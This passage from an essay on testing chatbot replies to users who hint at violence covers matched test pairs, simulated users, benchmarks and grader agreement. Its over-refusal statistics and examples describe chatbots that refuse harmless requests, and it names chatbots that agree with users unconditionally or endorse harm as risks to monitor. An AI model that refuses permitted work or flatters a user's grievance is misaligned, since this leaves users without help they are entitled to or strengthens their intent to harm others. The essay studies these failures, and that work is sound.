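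Graders need detailed instructions to judge whether help is appropriate. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which proposes refusals based on psychology, suggests motivational interviewing for users who raise violence, a technique in which a counsellor helps someone find their own reasons to change. But it always puts suicide and self-harm first when a message raises several risks. That would be the wrong order for a user who has mentioned self-harm but is now on his way to attack somebody.

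Kind wording can still offend. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examines how models refuse requests, argues that some expressions of concern imply that the user is mentally ill, which can sound as judgmental as open criticism. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, users and professionals wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. One user advised them to "ask what somebody means".

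Evaluators need to ask users whether they would keep talking to the chatbot. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) measured reactions to refusals by having people rate an AI system from 1 to 5 on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and say whether they intended to use it again. A test of replies to hints of violence should also ask whether the reply made users more or less likely to talk to another person. High ratings aren't enough on their own, because an angry user may give them to a chatbot that agrees with everything he says.

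### Pairs that differ only in the risk cue

The most informative test conversations come in matched pairs. In both versions of the manager's case, the man describes the humiliation and asks when people leave on Fridays. In one he writes that the manager "will regret it", and in the other that he "still can't believe it". A chatbot that asks about violence only in the first version is responding to the hint. If it asks in both, it is treating anyone who is angry at work as a possible threat. If it asks in neither, it has missed the hint.

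A cue is a fair test of a chatbot only if it changes people's judgment. *Useless but Safe?* draws on an earlier benchmark, CASE-Bench, which paired each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context. For CASE-Bench, 21 people labeled each combination. *Useless but Safe?* dropped three categories because the context made no significant difference to those labels. Designers of a test for violence should show both versions of each pair to threat assessors and drop any pair whose versions the assessors would handle the same way.

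*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses safe and unsafe versions of the same dialogue and adds questions about what the user intends. This can reveal whether a model failed to notice the danger or noticed it and answered anyway. Because the questions hint at the danger, testers should ask them only after the chatbot has replied normally.

### Several turns, chats and languages

A grader should judge each reply by what the chatbot could have known at the time. *DailySafe* has a rule against penalising a reply for a hazard that becomes identifiable only later. In the manager's case, a chatbot shouldn't lose marks for sympathising with the man before he wrote that the manager would regret it.

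*DelusionEval* replays fixed transcripts, so no user responds to the chatbot's new reply. This is a serious limitation when the best reply is a question. A simulated user could play the man and explain that he is resigning, refuse to answer, or admit that he wants to hurt the manager. Testers could then record how soon the chatbot asks and whether it becomes helpful again after an innocent explanation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) took a similar approach with suicidal users and found that Claude and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first response.

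Simulated users are not yet good at hinting. Bentley and colleagues told theirs to disclose suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians rated the users' communication as only somewhat realistic, and some found it repetitive. Experts should therefore check simulated conversations before anyone uses them to compare chatbots.

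Some test conversations should be very long. In *DelusionEval*, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, and GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as the context grew. *DelusionEval* didn't test memory systems, so other tests should put the threat in one chat and the question in another a few days later, with the product's memory and safety summaries switched on.

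Graders also need to see the user's earlier chats. A grader who saw only Thursday's chat would have no reason to object to "around five o'clock". *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored 5,657 real conversations with and without information the user had given earlier, and rated the replies less safe when that information was included. The grader's instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so the missing information may not explain the whole difference.

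Native speakers should write the conversations in each language, because a translated threat may sound odd or lose its ambiguity. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of over-refusal, similarly built its French and German lists of refusal phrases from what models wrote in those languages, not from translations.

### Scoring the manager's case and a look-alike

A flat refusal to the man with the Friday question passes on withholding, but it doesn't discourage him or offer help, and it is useless to him if he is resigning. The engaged reply passes on recognition and withholding. It doesn't yet suggest where to get help, so the grader should score the whole conversation. If the man explains that he is resigning and the chatbot then helps with his letter, it also passes on usefulness.

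A look-alike could come from a woman whose husband has hit her. She writes that he "will regret it" if he touches her again, then asks when warehouse shifts usually end on Fridays, because she wants to pack and leave while he is at work. The risky version would be the same message, except that she writes that he "will regret it" on Friday instead of if he touches her again.

A chatbot that notices her hint but asks only whether she plans to hurt him misses the danger she is in. The criteria in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), written for teenagers at risk from another person, are a better guide to helping her. They require the chatbot to acknowledge the user's concern without blame, check for immediate danger and suggest a feasible way to get protection. After she explains her situation, the chatbot should help her plan a safe departure and suggest a domestic violence service. A grader should fail it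 on usefulness if it keeps warning her about violence.

### Choosing between two systems

Suppose testers run two systems on 200 risky and 200 harmless conversations, then estimate what would happen in a million real conversations, of which 1,000 are risky.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious in risky test conversations | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Cautious in harmless test conversations | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
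| Risky real conversations caught | 900 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 |
| Harmless real conversations treated with caution | 299,700 of 999,000 | 29,970 of 999,000 |

System A catches 150 more risky conversations but treats 269,730 more harmless ones with caution, or about 1,800 for each extra risky one. A is therefore better only if a cautious reply in a risky conversation does more than about 1,800 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm.

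Which system is better depends on how much a cautious reply burdens a harmless user. Suppose caution prevents an attack in one out of every 1,000 risky conversations. Each extra attack prevented then requires about 1.8 million unnecessary cautious replies. If each is a polite question that takes ten seconds to answer, users spend about 5,000 hours in total, which many people would accept to prevent a serious attack. If each is a refusal that delays the user by ten minutes, the total is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. If caution means pausing the account or calling the police, system B is clearly better.

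Besides taking up time, the additional cautious replies could reduce trust. If one in 100 of them put someone off confiding in the chatbot, system A would lose the trust of about 2,700 people per million conversations.

These estimates assume that the harmless test conversations are typical of real ones. But the harmless conversations in a good test are look-alikes, which are much harder to tell apart from risky conversations than requests for recipes are. If look-alikes made up only 1% of harmless real conversations and the rest never triggered caution, A would wrongly treat about 3,000 conversations with caution and B about 300. A would then give 18 extra unnecessary cautious replies for each extra risky conversation it caught, instead of 1,800. A company therefore needs to know how common look-alikes are before choosing between A and B.

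The test is also too small to measure B's false alarms well. With six in 200, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. Testers should use many more harmless conversations than risky ones, because even a low false-alarm rate affects many people.

### Over-refusal benchmarks and their successors

Researchers have measured over-refusal for several years. XSTest, an early benchmark, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, many containing words that sound dangerous. It showed that models often refused these prompts because of a single word. OR-Bench later expanded this approach to 80,000 prompts, and newer sets such as FalseReject are harder. Jordan tried the following benchmarks on six models in August 2026, counting only refusals that the models wrote themselves.

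| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Range of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes between current models. The harder sets still do, but like XSTest they consist of single prompts, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still treat every angry employee as a suspect. *Useless but Safe?* is a better successor to XSTest in this respect because its conversations can run over several turns, though all its users are harmless.

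*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that claims of legal authority could make small models refuse more often. A test should therefore include cases in which police officers, threat assessors and lawyers explain why they are asking about violence.

### How far graders agree

Experts can disagree about whether a reply is safe. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies were desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often use a corrected measure called kappa:

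kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. If OpenAI's clinicians had approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all replies belong in one category. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model grader agreed with human judgements 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

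Agreement between raters can be much worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to mental health prompts. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that one psychiatrist put safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their ratings would hide a real disagreement about what the chatbot should do.

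Bentley and colleagues found much higher agreement between clinicians, 0.77 on a similar chance-corrected measure. Their scoring form broke each judgement into specific items, and the clinicians trained together beforehand. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. Even in this study, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

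Model graders are cheaper and can be consistent, but they can all make the same mistake. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. Bentley's main model grader matched the clinicians' consensus well overall (0.81), but agreed with them less when users disclosed less, which is a problem when testing responses to hints. Agreement also varies by criterion, with kappas from 0.34 to 1.00 in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). Moore's labels for violence performed poorly in the earlier study of chat logs. *DelusionEval* reuses the same grading instructions with a different model, so its figures for violence are also uncertain.

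None of these studies tested whether violence-prevention experts agree when they judge chatbot replies to users who hint at harming others. Until someone tests this, at least three such experts should independently grade each difficult conversation. Testers should publish how the experts' grades differed, and use model graders only for measures on which the models' grades match the experts'.

### Measuring the replies instead of the users

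In November 2026, Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft proposed monitoring the chatbot for risky behaviour instead of detecting harm to the user. Harm may develop over months and depend on circumstances the company knows nothing about, whereas the company controls the chatbot's replies and can check them immediately. They proposed monitoring eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships and promising to agree with the user unconditionally. Their best detector had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76 on test replies, but only one person had labelled those replies, and Akpinar and colleagues have yet to show which patterns of behaviour predict harm.

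The eight behaviours don't include encouraging violence, but they do include promising unconditional agreement, which could strengthen a grievance, and helping someone monitor a person without permission, which matters for stalking. A version of the list for violence could add agreeing that someone deserves to be hurt. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) already scores whether a chatbot endorses harm to others. It also scores whether the chatbot reinforces cycles of reassurance, which would matter for a user with harm-themed OCD.

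Leaving out what users write protects their privacy, but it also limits what the detectors can find. "Most people leave around five" looks fine to a grader who doesn't know that the user has just threatened his manager. Monitoring only the replies could therefore reveal that a chatbot is encouraging anger, but it would usually miss a failure to notice a hint.

### Why real outcomes are hard to measure

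Tests with simulated users can't show whether better replies prevent violence, which is the most important question. A randomised trial comparing two kinds of reply would have to be enormous. Suppose one user in a million commits an attack each year and the better reply would prevent a fifth of those attacks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 630 attacks across the two groups, which means following around 700 million users for a year. They would also have to give half of those users the reply they believed was worse.

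Evaluators cannot count the attacks a chatbot prevents. If the man with the Friday question answers the chatbot, calms down and goes home, his case looks the same as if he had only ever meant to resign. A fall in recorded threats is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less violent or only more careful about what they type.

Companies hold most of the relevant data. Moore and colleagues had conversations from only 18 people, while OpenAI can measure how often signs of danger appear across all of ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that small changes in how it measures rare conversations can greatly change the numbers, and it gave no figure for harm to others.

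Companies could still measure some of what happens between a chatbot's reply and a possible attack. They could randomly vary how the chatbot asks about violence and compare how many users answer, accept help or leave the conversation. With users' consent, researchers could ask them weeks later whether they had spoken to anyone. These outcomes are imperfect measures, since a user may accept help and still attack someone, but they are common enough to study.

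### What a public report would need to contain

Published safety results often leave out harm to others. The contents list of one system card from Anthropic, a safety report on a model, has separate sections for harmful requests, harmless requests and conversations of several turns. Under mental health, it lists suicide and self-harm and disordered eating, but nothing on users who may hurt someone else. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report could fill this gap if it included:

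- scores for each of the six quantities, with risky and harmless conversations reported separately
- results for hints and open threats, by language and age group, with the number of conversations behind each figure
- the previous version's scores, so that readers can tell what an improvement of 52% means
- an estimate of how common risky conversations and look-alikes are in real use, and how the company arrived at it
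- separate counts of model refusals, blocked requests, ended chats, paused accounts and referrals
- the number of appeals and how many succeeded
- who graded the replies, how often they disagreed and what they disagreed about

The company shouldn't publish all of its test conversations, because developers could train their models to pass them and dangerous users could learn which wording avoids attention. An independent group could instead keep a hidden set and run it on the chatbots the public uses. Testing a model outside its product can give different results, since the product may add instructions, filters and memory.
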